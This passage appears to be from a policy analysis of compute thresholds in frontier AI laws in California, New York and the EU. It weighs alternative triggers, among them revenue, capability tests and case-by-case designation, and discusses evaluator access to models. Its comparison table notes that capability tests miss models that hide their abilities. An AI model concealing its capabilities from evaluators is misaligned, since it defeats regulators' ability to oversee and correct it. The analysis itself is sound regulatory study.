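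The 2026 disclosures bear out Hooker's claim about the changing relationship. A regulator who learned only that a Claude model took 9×10^25 operations couldn't tell whether it was an unremarkable model or one of the year's most advanced. But the disclosures don't show that thresholds fail to reduce risk. Anthropic's wording implies that some of its models exceeded 10^26, and one such model is enough to make the company a frontier developer in California, with a duty to publish a safety framework. For models below the threshold, the company escapes duties that apply to individual models, such as the report at release and mandatory reporting of incidents.

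The defenders' claim that a high threshold spares small companies also holds up. The models that fell below California's threshold came from one of the richest AI developers, and nothing in the disclosure suggests that the threshold burdened a startup. The defenders' assumption that a high threshold covers the models most in need of attention has held up less well. Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and capability, but thought this might happen gradually. The American states have kept the 2023 threshold, though California is reviewing it.

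The EU's threshold of 10^25 probably misses fewer capable models. McCandlish expects a threshold at that level to cover more Claude models, so at least some of them are probably between the two thresholds. Anthropic hasn't said that any advanced model was trained with less than 10^25.

### What a regulator could verify instead

| Trigger | What officials could check | When it can first apply | What it misses |
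|---|---|---|---|
| Lower compute threshold | Training logs, chip-hours and bills | Before training | Efficient models, again, after a few years |
| Company revenue or research spending | Audited accounts | Before training | Capable models from smaller companies |
| Capability tests | Scores, by repeating the tests | When a working model exists | Models that officials can't access, or that hide their abilities |
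| Case-by-case designation | Any evidence about the particular model | When officials learn of the model | Models nobody has brought to their attention |

A lower compute threshold would be the simplest change, because developers already know how to count operations and the EU already uses 10^25. But declarations would be no easier to check, and a run a tenth the size is easier to hide among other work. Officials would also have about twice as many models to deal with, based on the 2028 projection.

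**Company size** is the easiest of these to verify, because auditors already examine the accounts, but deciding which money counts is difficult. A company that puts AI into its search engine and office software would have to say how much of its revenue is "AI-derived", the term in Anthropic's framework, and accounts don't usually show that.

Anthropic's proposal covers only developers that meet both a company-size condition and a compute condition. A company with $300 million in revenue and $600 million in research spending could train a model with 5×10^25 FLOP and have no duties under this proposal, though it would have to notify the European Commission if it put the model on the EU market. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* pairs this scope with a government power to block or deter the release of dangerous models, which makes the exemption for smaller companies easier to understand.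 The case for exempting them is weaker when the duty only requires a company to report a number.

New York's law originally set a floor of $100 million in compute costs. It also covered models distilled from larger ones, and distillation is one of the main ways to get a capable model from a small training run. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

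Capability tests measure what regulators care about. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in August 2026 that the present definitions have no strong technical basis, impose a "compliance tax" on developers of fairly harmless models, and leave out risky ones. It wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

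Anthropic's disclosure supports the second complaint more than the first. The think tank relies on Epoch AI's projections as evidence that the rules will cover too much, including one of over 200 notable models above 10^26 by 2030, and the disclosure suggests that these projections may be too high. The proposal's two aims can also conflict, because the think tank wants the category to stay small, but a definition based on dangerous capabilities would cover more and more models as training gets cheaper.

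Officials could repeat a capability test on any released model, but the result would depend on how much compute they let the model use per answer. The law would have to fix that amount or require tests at several levels. Tests would also come too late to trigger duties that apply during training. Anthropic thinks a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

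Testing an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access. Anthropic's framework would give independent evaluators access to the company's most capable models and an unredacted risk report, and let them publish their disagreements. It would also bar them from disclosing a model's architecture, cost or size, so an evaluator could announce that a model was dangerous but not how little compute its training had used. A legislature would need that figure to decide whether its threshold still worked. METR faced a similar limit when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence.

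**Case-by-case designation** lets officials act on whatever evidence they have, including test results, incidents and the number of users. Both the European Commission and the US National Security Agency already have a form of this power. A developer can't avoid designation by keeping its compute just under a published figure. However, it has no way to know in advance whether its model will be covered, and two similar models may be treated differently. If a company uses a model only internally, officials would probably have to learn of it from an employee, an embedded evaluator or an accident.
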